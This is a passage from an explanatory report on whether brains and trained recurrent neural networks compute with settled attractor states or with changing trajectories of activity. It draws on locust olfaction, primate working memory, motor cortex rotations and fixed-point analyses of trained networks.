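Experimenters can also reverse the order of the stimuli. *The contribution of temporal coding to odor coding and odor perception* describes a test in which people smelled two odours in quick succession and, eight seconds later, smelled them again in the same or the opposite order. They had to say whether the two presentations were the same. Each odour lasted 200 milliseconds and the gap did not vary within a trial, so people could not use total duration to tell the presentations apart.

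### From decoding to use

None of these decoders shows that the network, or anything connected to it, uses the information. Gwilliams and colleagues make this point about their own 2022 results. Many features of a random reservoir's recent input can be decoded from its activity, including features that its trained readout ignores. Probes on language models raise the same problem.

Behaviour is better evidence that the brain uses the timing of neural activity. Rebello, McTavish and colleagues (2014), in *Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System*, found that mice could detect timing differences as small as 13 milliseconds in the activity of glomeruli, the clusters where the fibres of smell receptors end. Some part of the mouse's brain must be sensitive to that timing, but the result doesn't show whether that part responds to the path of activity or to a single later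 state into which the timing has been converted.

A more direct test changes the path but keeps the endpoint. In an artificial network, a researcher can swap the first two states, A and B, restore C at the third step, and see whether the output changes. The leaky reader's final activity would change from 1.25 to 1.5, while a readout of the endpoint would stay the same. Any slow variables, such as the fatigue in Gros's networks, must also match at the end, or the endpoints are not equal. Changing the path should affect the output of the Continuous Thought Machine, an artificial model designed to build its output from the history of its units' activity.

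In animals this intervention is much harder. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment in which animals saw feedback about activity in their own motor cortex and could earn a reward by running a natural sequence of that activity backwards. They could not do it, which suggests that the circuit's wiring constrains the sequence. The result doesn't show whether the order carries a message, since wiring could force activity along a fixed path that nothing downstream uses.

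In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned whether a dynamical system needs representations at all. His main example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed. He pointed out that the angle matches the speed only at equilibrium, because the arms lag behind. He also argued that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too complex for the idea of representation to capture.

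Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that a representation can lag behind what it represents, or even be wrong, and that one thing can stand in for another while the two influence each other. The angle is a representation because the valve mechanism uses it as a stand-in for speed. Bechtel draws on a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell, in which one thing designates another only relative to a process that takes the first as input and whose behaviour thereby depends on the second. By this definition, the path A, B, C represents an order for the leaky reader but not for a readout of the endpoint.

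Van Gelder was also less opposed to representation than the example suggests. Bechtel quotes a passage by van Gelder and Robert Port allowing that states, attractors and trajectories can all have representational status. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) later defended the idea that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis.

The governor itself shows how a path can contain more than its user takes from it. In the standard model, the angle θ of the arms obeys

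d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The angle alone gives the speed only when the arms are still. But anyone who also knows how fast the angle is changing, and how that rate is changing, can solve the equation for ω at any moment. If the arms are passing through 60 degrees on their way up and still gaining speed, the engine is running faster than if they were resting at 60 degrees. A short film of the arms therefore reveals the engine's exact speed, even during the lag. The valve responds only to the angle, so an engineer who calculated the speed from the film would be using information that the governor never uses.

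## Do brains use settled states or trajectories?

Neuroscientists can record hundreds of neurons, but to learn whether a brain uses settled states or the activity along the way, they also need to know what the next neurons in line respond to. The locust's sense of smell is one of the few systems in which they have measured both.

### Odours in the locust

Smell receptors on a locust's antennae send signals to the antennal lobe. About 800 projection neurons there relay the signals to some 50,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a likely site of odour memory. Mazor and Laurent published the best-known experiment on this pathway in 2005. *Neural Dynamics and Population Coding in the Insect Brain* (Mazor, 2005) describes it in detail. The data came from 99 projection neurons in 10 locusts exposed to five odours for 0.3, 1 or 3 seconds. Mazor counted each neuron's spikes in 50-millisecond bins,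 so each moment of a response became a point in a 99-dimensional space.

During a three-second odour pulse, activity changed quickly at first and reached a fixed point specific to the odour after 1.5 to 2 seconds. When the odour stopped, activity returned to rest by a different route. After pulses of a second or less, activity never reached a fixed point. Mazor notes that natural odours usually arrive in short, intermittent puffs, so a locust's neural activity may rarely reach the fixed point outdoors.

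The average distance between the paths for different odours peaked about 100 milliseconds after the odour began. It then fell to a lower plateau and peaked again 250 to 300 milliseconds after the odour ended. Repeated trials with the same odour were also more alike during the changing phases than at the fixed point. Mazor took 50-millisecond slices from individual trials and assigned each to the odour whose average slice at that time was nearest. Accuracy, which would be 20% by chance, rose to almost 100% within 100 to 200 milliseconds and fell to about 80% in the middle of the three-second pulses. The paths for two chemically similar alcohols overlapped at their fixed points but were easy to separate just after the odour began or ended.

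A drop to 80% is modest, since most of the odours could still be identified from the steady state. The Kenyon cells provide stronger evidence that transients matter. Mazor recorded 20 of them during ten-second pulses of six odours. They fired 0.49 spikes per second in the first second and 0.24 in the second after the odour stopped. Over the last eight seconds of the pulse, the rate was 0.059, hardly above the resting rate of 0.045. The Kenyon cells barely responded during those eight seconds, even though the projection neurons were still signalling the odour's identity. *A spatiotemporal coding mechanism for background invariant odor recognition* likewise describes the transient phases as the main driver of spikes downstream.

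It is less clear that Kenyon cells respond to the motion itself. Projection neurons tend to fire together in waves about 50 milliseconds apart. Each wave excites the Kenyon cells and also triggers inhibition that reaches them half a cycle later, so a Kenyon cell can add up its inputs for only a fraction of a cycle before it starts again. When Mazor's collaborator Perez-Orive blocked this inhibition with a drug, the cells' median probability of responding to an odour rose from 0.09 to 0.59. A Kenyon cell therefore responds to something like a snapshot of projection neuron activity. This is a time-varying code, in the sense used earlier, and it changes quickly. When Mazor's classifier used average slices from 150 milliseconds too early or too late, its accuracy during the first second fell from 97% to between 52% and 56%.

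The waves are also strongest while the activity is changing, and they weaken at the fixed point. Kenyon cell firing had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of well-synchronized spikes, compared with 0.42 for the projection neurons' overall firing rate. So the Kenyon cells may fall silent at the fixed point because their inputs are no longer synchronized, rather than because the pattern has stopped changing. An experimenter would have to hold the pattern constant while keeping the inputs synchronized to separate the two explanations.

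Theorists also disagree about what produces the path. Rabinovich and colleagues proposed their sequences of saddles partly to explain these neurons, but the original version of that theory did not predict a fixed point during long pulses. Mazor points to later work in which a chain of saddles can end at a fixed point. Buckley and Nowotny (2011), in *Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points*, object that models with realistic neurons had needed non-standard assumptions about synapses to produce saddle sequences. They propose instead that an odour moves the network's fixed point, and that the activity travels towards the new position and then back when the odour ends. The locust would then be using the activity's path towards an attractor, which the activity rarely reaches.

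In honey bees too, later stages of processing seem to respond before the path is complete. *Ensemble Response in Mushroom Body Output Neurons of the Honey Bee* found that neurons two synapses beyond the antennal lobe respond faster than the odour pattern in the lobe develops.

### Working memory in monkeys

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often keep firing while a monkey remembers something. In the standard task, the monkey sees a cue, waits for a few seconds and then looks at where the cue was. Many cells fire throughout the wait, and which ones fire depends on the remembered location. An attractor network would produce this kind of persistent activity, which for decades was the main biological evidence for such networks.

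Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, complicated this picture. Two monkeys had learned to pair three cues with three target images. Each trial showed a cue, then up to three wrong images, then the right one, and the monkey had to hold its gaze still until the right image disappeared. The researchers pooled 627 neurons and applied the cross-temporal decoding described earlier. A decoder trained 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue could identify it only between about 100 and 200 milliseconds and performed at chance later, although decoders trained at those later times did well. But a decoder trained at 400 to 450 milliseconds kept working into the delay.

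Consistent with this, the speed of the activity through state space returned to its level before the cue by 400 milliseconds. So despite the paper's title, the memory itself looked fairly settled, and the changing code belonged mostly to the processing of the cue. Surprisingly, total firing had also fallen nearly to baseline by the delay, and the remaining pattern resembled neither the response to the cue nor the response to the coming target.

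Stokes and colleagues suggest that the cue briefly changes the strength of synapses, so that the network responds differently to the next image. The review *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* develops this idea and draws a parallel with the locust. If this idea is right, spikes show only part of the network's state. Consistent with it, information about the cue weakened after each wrong image and was no longer statistically significant by the third delay, although the monkey still needed it. But only some trials had a third delay, so the test was less sensitive there.

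Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from four monkeys in three versions of the eye-movement task. The activity patterns changed as the animals took in the cue, stored it and responded, but the geometry of the code, meaning how similar the patterns for different locations were, stayed the same throughout. This is possible because a set of points can move through state space without the distances between them changing.

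### Can one readout follow a changing memory?

If the code changes during the delay, a downstream area would have to track how each neuron's preferences shift, as the 2021 review *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* explains. The review's answer relies on a 2017 study by Murray and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of prefrontal neurons from two tasks, one about the location of a cue and the other about the frequency of a vibration on the finger. The activity of individual neurons varied a great deal over time, but the population contained a stable subspace, a small set of directions in which the pattern for each remembered item stayed the same.

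The two units described earlier, which took turns carrying a message, have such a direction because their summed activity stays constant. An experimenter who looks at either unit alone will still report an unstable memory.

Distractors provide a harder test. In earlier work, the prefrontal code had changed form when a distractor appeared during the delay, even though the animal still remembered the original item. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to find a subspace that carried the memory in the same way before and after the change. This shows that a fixed readout could work, but not that a real circuit uses one, because the algorithm could use labelled data from both periods and a circuit would have to learn the same weights on its own.

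Neurons may also differ in how they contribute to memory. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) compared four prefrontal regions and found the strongest memory signals in ventrolateral neurons whose activity was intrinsically slow to change. A sample with many such neurons will make memory look more persistent than a sample with few.

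The slow movement during delays that Cueva and colleagues detected also narrows down the possible mechanisms. They compared three kinds of model across four sets of monkey recordings. In a simple attractor model, activity stops changing, so it should be impossible to decode how much time has passed. In a random reservoir with stabilized chaotic activity, time is easy to decode, and the path enters more dimensions the longer it runs. In the third, activity ramps slowly up or down, so time is decodable but the path stays within a few dimensions.

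The recordings matched the third kind. Cueva and colleagues could decode time with some precision, more so in tasks where the monkey needed to judge it, and the number of dimensions levelled off early. They conclude that both simple attractors and fast random reservoirs are poor models of these delays. A slow drift along a line of nearly stable states would still fit, so the result is stronger evidence against perfectly constant activity than against attractors in the broad sense.

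### Loading a memory, and turning it

Stroud and colleagues offer a different explanation for the early changes in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* (2023). They asked which input would leave the strongest memory in a network that can hold one. The obvious guess is an input that resembles the pattern to be stored. Their analysis and simulations showed that this is usually wrong, for a reason related to non-normal amplification. Suppose the network has a pattern p that persists and a pattern q that decays but drives p while it lasts:

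dp/dt = 3q

dq/dt = −q

A cue that adds 1 to p leaves a memory of size 1. A cue that adds 1 to q leaves a memory of size 3, because q keeps pushing p up while q fades. The best cue of the same size mixes the two, at about 72 degrees from p, and leaves a memory of about 3.2. World Wide's *Dynamic Coding*, a summary of a talk on this work, describes the best inputs as largely orthogonal to the activity that persists.

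A decoder trained just after a cue of the second kind would perform at chance later, once all the activity was in p. An experimenter would see a changing code followed by a stable one, roughly as Stokes and colleagues reported, even though the network stores the memory in a settled state. Stroud and colleagues also devised a measure of how efficiently a circuit loads information and used it to confirm a prediction of the theory in recordings from monkeys. Their account resolves much of the conflict between persistent and changing activity, and it makes a changing code just after a cue weak evidence against attractors.

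Ritter and Chadwick (2025) proposed that memory activity rotates through many dimensions and never needs to settle. A rotation preserves the distances between states, so two memories can stay equally far apart while the activity keeps changing. Suppose two remembered items start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the activity makes a quarter turn each second. The items stay 2 apart, but a decoder trained on their starting positions is at chance after one second and misclassifies both items after two.

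Such reversals in a cross-temporal grid would be a clear sign of rotation in a single plane. If activity rotates in many planes at different speeds, the reversals can cancel and leave only a gradual loss of generalization, which is much harder to distinguish from drift. The stable subspace in Murray's data suggests that at least part of the memory doesn't rotate.

### Movement

Rotation first became prominent in research on the motor cortex. In 2012 Churchland and colleagues analysed neurons recorded while monkeys made many different reaches. They fitted the changes in population activity with the rule dx/dt = Mx and restricted M to matrices that produce pure rotation, such as

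M = (0, −ω; ω, 0)

for two dimensions, with the rows separated by a semicolon and ω setting the speed. A rule of this kind captured a substantial part of the activity during a reach. The state turned in the same direction for all reaches, although reaching isn't a rhythmic movement, and the activity at the end of the preparation period determined where on the circle it began. On this view, preparation sets the starting state and the circuit's own dynamics then generate the pattern that drives the muscles.

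However, if two neurons rise and fall in the same rhythm, with one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, their joint activity traces a circle whether one drives the other or both follow a signal from elsewhere. The restriction on M also excludes decay. When *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* fitted a linear model to single reaches, the dynamics were similar from day to day but included substantial exponential decay. Activity that decays this much needs continuing input, or a nonlinearity that a linear model doesn't capture, to last through a long movement.

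The rotational activity may also carry little information about which movement the animal is making. *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* separated the activity common to all movements from the activity that depended on the object and its location. The common activity had fairly simple rotational dynamics, while the activity that distinguished movements gradually shifted into new dimensions, which is a time-varying code. According to the study, the common activity may partly reflect the experiment, in which every movement had a clear beginning and end.

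Decoding cannot show whether the circuit itself enforces these paths, so in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues tried to make monkeys break them. They used a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. They first measured the natural time courses of motor cortex activity and then challenged the monkeys to violate them. In one test, described earlier, the monkeys could not run a natural sequence backwards.

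If the circuit's own dynamics move the state at velocity F(x), running the same path backwards at the same speed requires a velocity of −F(x). The rest of the brain would therefore have to supply an input of −2F(x) at every point on the path, twice as strong as the circuit's own drive and in the opposite direction. The monkeys' failure is good evidence that they could not supply this input. It fits the idea that connections within the motor cortex shape the path, though the inputs from other areas might themselves follow a fixed course that the animal cannot change.

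Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the work, compares the finding to reaching a plateau when practising a tennis serve, and concludes that these time courses cannot change *rapidly*. Long training might reshape the connections and so make new paths possible.

### An attractor, or a steady input?

If activity stays in one place during a delay, it is tempting to call the place an attractor of the circuit. The self-exciting unit described at the start of the report shows why a recording may not justify this. That unit holds itself at 0.957 with no input. Compare it with a unit that has no feedback but receives a constant input of 0.957:

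dx/dt = −x + 0.957

Both units stay at the same level indefinitely and respond similarly to a small disturbance. If something lowers the activity of each by 0.1, the remaining error after one unit of time is about 0.044 for the self-exciting unit and 0.037 for the driven one, a difference that noise would easily hide. The driven unit also has a stable fixed point, but its input sets that point, and the unit itself stores nothing.

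Experimenters can distinguish the driven unit from the self-exciting one by removing the input, since only the self-exciting unit's activity then stays high. They can also push the activity down to −0.2, after which the driven unit returns to 0.957 and the self-exciting one settles at −0.957. In a brain, however, the constant input might come from another region that nobody is recording, and it may be impossible to switch off without disturbing everything else.

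Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, partly separate recurrent dynamics from external input without a perturbation. They subtract the average path for a condition from each trial. If the external input is the same on every trial, the subtraction removes it. The remainder behaves like a small nudge that grows or shrinks according to the Jacobian along the path, so the brain's own variability replaces an experimenter's nudges. In monkeys making decisions with eye movements, this analysis indicated that prefrontal dynamics were stable and that the strong rotations during the eye movements came from inputs. But the method can give wrong results if the input also varies from trial to trial, and small nudges alone could not have distinguished the two units above.

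### The best evidence for attractors

The fly's heading circuit passes the harder tests. Its bump of activity persists in darkness, when the fly can see no landmarks. In 2017 Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons at another position on the ring. This replaced the fly's own bump with an artificial one, which the circuit then maintained. A bump that only followed the fly's senses would have returned to its original position. The wiring also has the form the theory requires, so the recordings, the anatomy and the perturbation all support the same mechanism.

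Sleep offers a similar test in mammals. Peyrache and colleagues reported in 2015 that a mouse's head-direction cells keep their firing relationships during sleep. Cells that prefer similar headings continue to fire together, and the activity stays on the ring as it drifts, even though the head is still and the senses provide almost no information about direction.

The evidence from the hippocampus is more mixed. Its place cells fire when an animal is at particular locations, and they often form a different map for each environment. In 2005 Wills and colleagues trained rats in a square box and a circular one, then put them in boxes of intermediate shapes. The place cells switched abruptly from one map to the other instead of blending them, as a network with two basins of attraction should. Leutgeb and colleagues also used intermediate shapes in an experiment published that year, but the maps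 changed gradually, so the outcome depends on the training or the setting.

In *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making*, Balaguer-Ballester, Lapish and colleagues (2011) point out that experiments of this kind also have another limitation. They show where activity ends up as the stimulus changes, but they don't show neighbouring trajectories flowing towards that state. To look for this flow, the researchers recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex of rats that collected food from the arms of a maze, waited, and then had to remember which arms were still baited.

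The paths crossed and the flow looked disordered when plotted using only the recorded firing rates. Balaguer-Ballester and colleagues therefore added delayed copies of the firing rates, which can stand in for unrecorded variables, and products of several neurons' rates. In this larger space, activity moved consistently towards a separate region for each phase of the task. Adding so many dimensions makes it easy to find patterns in noise, so the researchers checked their results on held-out trials and with scrambled phase labels. These checks don't rule out that changing input drew the activity to each region, since a rat choosing an arm sees and does different things from a rat that is eating.

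### Small activity and large decisions

Perturbations have been especially informative in the premotor cortex of mice, where activity during a delay predicts whether the animal will lick left or right. Inagaki and colleagues found in 2019 that this activity moves towards one of two end points. When they briefly disturbed it with light, it usually recovered and continued to the same end point. On some trials it went to the other end point instead, and the mouse then made the wrong choice. A driven state would also have recovered, but it would not be expected to switch end points.

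Daie, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found that the end points are only part of the explanation in the same area. Activity outside the directions that encode the task accounts for little of the variance in the recordings but strongly affects the mouse's choice, so large, easily decoded activity does not always matter most.

The two-unit chain from the discussion of fading memory illustrates how this is possible. After one time unit, a nudge to the driving unit has six times as much effect on the driven unit as an equal nudge to the driven unit itself. Activity in the driving unit can therefore be one-sixth as large as activity in the driven unit and still have the same effect on the outcome.

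These results are compatible with one attractor for each choice. The attractors would limit where the activity can end, and small differences in earlier activity would help determine which one it reaches. Recording only the end points would show what the mouse decided but could miss the earlier activity that influenced the decision.

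## What do recurrent networks learn under ordinary training?

Researchers can put an artificial network in any state and compute where it goes next, which they can't do with brain recordings. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in the output. The target specifies only the output, so the activity inside the network may settle or keep changing, and researchers have to find out which after training.

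### Finding the points where activity stops

The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak. If F(x) is the velocity of the network's activity in state x, they define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

In discrete time, F(x) is the next state minus the current one, so q is half the squared distance between a state and its successor. q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimisation program starts from a state the network visits during its task and adjusts it, keeping the weights fixed, until q stops falling. Each search finds one local minimum of q, so researchers repeat it from many starting states.

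Running the network forward would find only its stable points, and running it backward would find only the points that repel activity in every direction. Neither method would find saddles, but q is zero there too, so a search that minimizes q can find them. For example, in the one-variable ghost equation, dx/dt = m + x², when m = −0.01, q is zero at both x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, although activity moves away from 0.1. When m = 0.01, there is no fixed point, but q still has a minimum of 0.00005 at x = 0, in the middle of the ghost.

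The analyst then computes the Jacobian at each point found, which gives a linear approximation of the dynamics nearby. At a slow point, the remaining velocity adds a small constant term to this approximation. Sussillo and Barak treat the approximation as useful only for perturbations whose linear effect is larger than both the constant term and the nonlinear terms.

### The flip-flop cube

Their best-known example is a three-bit flip-flop, named after the electronic circuit that stores a bit. The network has three inputs, which are usually zero but occasionally pulse to 1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network has to store any of eight combinations.

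Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, searched for fixed points from 600 states, and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination, and they lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, which led to neighbouring corners. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

To test whether the saddles mattered, the researchers varied the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the activity passed closer to a saddle before returning to its old corner, until a large enough pulse sent it to the new corner. The saddle therefore lies on the boundary that the activity must cross to reach the new corner.

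Three separate copies of the self-exciting unit described earlier would produce a similar cube. Each copy has two stable points and an unstable one at zero, so together they have 27 fixed points. Eight are stable corners, 12 are saddles in the middle of the edges, six are in the middle of the faces, and one is at the centre. The trained network also stored each memory at a stable corner and switched between memories along the edges, although it was not three separate units and its saddles don't match this count. A readout needs only the corners, so the paths between them change the memory but don't store it.

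Other tasks produced different arrangements of fixed and slow points. A 200-unit network learned to output a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. For each frequency, the activity looped around an unstable fixed point without reaching it, and the imaginary part of that point's unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency. A 100-unit network that averaged the last two input pulses developed a plane of slow points that stored both values. Sussillo and Barak ran this network for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds in a normal trial, to show the activity drifting across the plane.

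### The same layout in thousands of networks

A single network might have found an unusual solution, so Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They used four architectures, including the long short-term memory network, which uses learned gates to control how much of the old state it keeps. They also varied network size, the function f, the penalty on large weights and the random starting weights.

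They compared the networks in two ways. First, they tested how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks that received the same inputs. By this measure, networks differed systematically with architecture and with f. In one task, trained networks with a rectified linear f were more like untrained networks with the same f than like trained networks with tanh.

The second comparison ignored the shape of the activity. The researchers started each flip-flop network 100 times close to each of its fixed points and recorded which fixed point it went to each time. The resulting maps of connections were very similar across architectures. The networks had the same eight stable states, joined by saddles in much the same way, even where the cubes had different shapes.

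This is good evidence of a common solution to the flip-flop task, but the method was biased towards finding agreement. It excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (less than 10% of the total). It also deliberately ignored the details of the transients, so two networks with the same fixed points could follow different paths between them and still count as alike. The third task was to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All architectures formed approximate line attractors on this task, but plain networks integrated along one slow direction, while gated networks integrated along many.

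Later studies found more variety in the solutions that networks learn. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) tested trained networks on conditions outside their training and sorted the solutions to each task into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for the same task and error measure, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many training runs.

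Ordinary training still tends to produce the usual solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) confirms that networks consistently learn line attractors for the task with two noisy inputs, although networks pushed away from the usual solution can hold flip-flop memories without stable points. Ságodi and colleagues trained a varied set of networks to hold an angle, and every one developed a slow, attracting surface, which is an approximate continuous attractor.

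In 2025, Marraffa and colleagues reinterpreted such a line in a decision network as a slow path. They found that while the stimulus is on, the network has two stable points, one for each choice, with an unstable point between them on a slow curve. The stimulus moves the unstable point, which shifts the boundary between the two basins. The activity can then reach the correct choice even when the input directly pushes it the wrong way. This revises the older account, in which the direction and size of the input determine where the activity leaves the line and so which choice it reaches. The 2025 method also does not require choosing a speed below which a point counts as slow.

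### Parts that several tasks share

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that a network that learns several tasks uses the same set of fixed points for tasks with similar requirements, rather than a separate set for each. They define a dynamical motif as the activity around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation, such as holding an angle in memory.

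In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it and then reports it. The input is constant within each stage of the trial, so each stage has its own fixed points. While the stimulus is on, activity moves towards a point that depends on the direction. When the stimulus goes off, activity relaxes onto a ring of nearly stable states, which holds the direction. This ring is at right angles to the readout's weights, so the network produces no output. The signal to respond changes the input, which tilts the ring towards the readout, and the stored direction appears in the output.

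To check that this was the same ring in both stages, the researchers changed the input gradually from its memory value to its response value, in steps of 5%, and found a ring at every step. They compared tasks in the same way. A task that required a response in the opposite direction shared the ring. In networks trained on 15 tasks, two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of stable points.

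Some tasks did not share a fixed point. When the input changed from that of a task requiring a delayed opposite response to that of one requiring an immediate matching response, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a different route between the two inputs might have revealed a connection. Switching off units gave more direct evidence of sharing. Silencing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, and it disrupted the fixed points in the response stage but not in the stimulus stage. Much larger networks without noise showed the same sharing, so a shortage of units doesn't explain it.

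Researchers now use these networks to test other methods. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes the 15 tasks because their fixed points are so informative. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted a new model to the activity of such a network, and fixed-point finding recovered the known ring in the fitted copy. This supports using fixed-point finding to describe networks whose input stays constant for a while.

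### Making one path stable

In all these examples, the network holds the memory in a state where its activity stops changing or nearly does. Timing tasks instead require the network to be in a different state at each moment. A chaotic network passes through many different states, but a small disturbance soon sends it down another path.

In the timing experiment described earlier, Laje and Buonomano removed this sensitivity only along one path. They adjusted the recurrent weights until each network reliably repeated its own two-second response to a brief pulse. Any other complex path would also have worked.

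The Lyapunov exponent measures stability as the average rate at which a small difference between two runs grows. Before training, the exponent was 7.12 per second, which is the 1,200-fold growth mentioned earlier. After training, it was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a second pulse that the networks were not trained on, the exponent fell from 7.29 to 3.05, so differences still grew about 21-fold per second. After the training period ended, eight of the ten networks became chaotic again and two entered limit cycles.

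A network with an exponent of zero can still correct disturbances that push activity off the path. If a disturbance pushes activity slightly forward along the path, the network runs slightly early from then on, and this difference neither grows nor shrinks. The trained path is therefore like a line attractor that the activity travels along, with errors in time instead of errors in the stored value.

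These networks show that a transient can be reliable, which answers a common objection to computing with trajectories. They are weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, because the researchers supplied the path. The researchers also trained the recurrent weights of similar networks using only the error in the output, which is closer to ordinary practice. The longest delay the networks could time was, on average, about five times as long when the researchers supplied the path.

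### Paths between slow states

Networks can also develop paths of activity that nobody supplies in training. Chaisangmongkon, Swaminathan and colleagues (2017), in *Computing by Robust Transience*, trained networks on a task designed for monkeys. The animal sees dots moving in one direction, waits about a second, sees a second set of dots, and reports whether both directions belong to the same learned category. The training target specified only the output, though the researchers also required sparse connections, positive activity and a quiet resting state.

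The first stimulus pushes activity out of its resting state into one of two regions, depending on the stimulus's category. When the stimulus disappears, activity moves along one of two narrowing "tunnels". The surrounding flow points towards the middle of each tunnel, so moderate noise doesn't push activity out. Near the end of the delay, activity slows down close to a fixed point.

The second stimulus exerts the same pull on activity whatever the first one was, but activity starts from one of two places. It therefore follows one of four routes, one for each combination of categories. After the stimulus ends, the two routes for a match lead to one stable state and the two for a mismatch lead to another. The network thus uses transients to remember and compare the categories, while attractors hold its resting state and its decision.

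Many units in the trained networks changed their category preference during a trial or had one only briefly, as did neurons recorded from the monkeys' parietal and prefrontal cortex. The memory could still be read out in the same way throughout the delay, because the largest category-related component of the activity changed little, although a smaller part of the signal did change.

Networks with the same training differed in whether the slow region at the end of the tunnel contained a stable point or a saddle. The training delays lasted 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, and accuracy stayed above 70% for delays of 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. With much longer delays, some networks kept the category indefinitely, while others lost it and drifted back to rest or to an arbitrary choice. The monkey recordings could not show whether a brain would keep or lose the category.

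### Which memory appears under which conditions

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to investigate what determines the mechanism they learn. The first task was one that constant activity cannot solve. The network starts in a given state and has to keep its output at 0 for a fixed delay, then switch it to 1.

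Small networks solved the task in two ways. Some formed a line of slow points, where activity lingered until it was time to respond. Others formed a limit cycle and used part of the cycle to keep time. During the trial, both produced the same kind of sequence, with units becoming active one after another. Afterwards, the first kind settled at a stable point, while the second repeated the sequence.

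The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affected which mechanism appeared. With a delay of 75 milliseconds, low rates produced slow points and higher rates produced limit cycles. In one network with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a line of slow points gradually bent into a loop during training.

The ghost equation helps explain why longer delays favour loops. As noted earlier, doubling the delay at a ghost means cutting m to a quarter, which requires smaller training steps, whereas a loop only has to turn at half the speed. In simple models of the two mechanisms, Kurtkaya and colleagues calculated that doubling the delay reduces the largest usable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points, but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles.

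Most of the 35,000 networks learned a fuller task, in which they had to remember which of two cues had appeared and respond on the matching output after a delay. Slow points appeared mainly at short delays and limit cycles at longer ones. When the networks also had to return their output to zero after responding, they learned limit cycles almost exclusively, because a limit cycle brings the activity back, while a path ending at a stable "respond" state would leave the output on. Adding a short period at the end of the trial therefore changed how the networks held the memory during the delay.

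These results don't divide neatly into attractors and transients. A limit cycle is an attractor, but the network uses its changing position on the loop. The slow-point networks end at a stable point, but they track time on the way there.

### Fixed and variable delays

Kurtkaya and colleagues used a fixed delay for each network. If the delay is always one second, the activity can take any path as long as it is in a suitable state at the end. If the delay varies from 0.8 to 2 seconds, every state the activity passes through in that interval has to produce the right answer when the next input arrives. A suitable state that stays constant meets this requirement throughout the interval. Changing activity can meet it too, but training then has to make each part of the path work.

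When Chaisangmongkon and colleagues trained networks with delays drawn from a wider range, stable states for the two categories became more likely. This is direct evidence that variable timing favours holding a state, though it comes from one task and the stable states were not guaranteed.

When the timing is fixed, a network can use a changing path of activity, but ordinary training often produces a held state instead. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that has to reproduce the size of an input pulse after a fixed delay, with its output unconstrained at all other times. Many paths could solve this task. But when training started from small weights, gradient descent, the usual training method, found a solution close to the one with the smallest weights, in which a single pattern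 persists.

Training that favors small weights also favors persistent activity, as a single unit shows. Suppose the unit has a self-connection w and an input weight b, and its activity is read out directly. Five time constants after a pulse of size 1, its output is be^(5(w−1)), which the task requires to equal 1. Without a self-connection, b must be about 148 to make up for the decay. With w = 1, the activity doesn't decay, so b = 1 is enough. The squared weights add up to about 22,000 in the first case and 2 in the second.

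Noise during training can also favour stable states. The cue-matching networks in *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* held the first cue near a stable state, although their fixed delay of 250 milliseconds would have allowed them to use a path of activity instead. With more noise in training and adjustable time constants, the inhibitory units became slower and the stable states moved closer to instability. Training thus solved the tuning problem mentioned earlier without manual adjustment.

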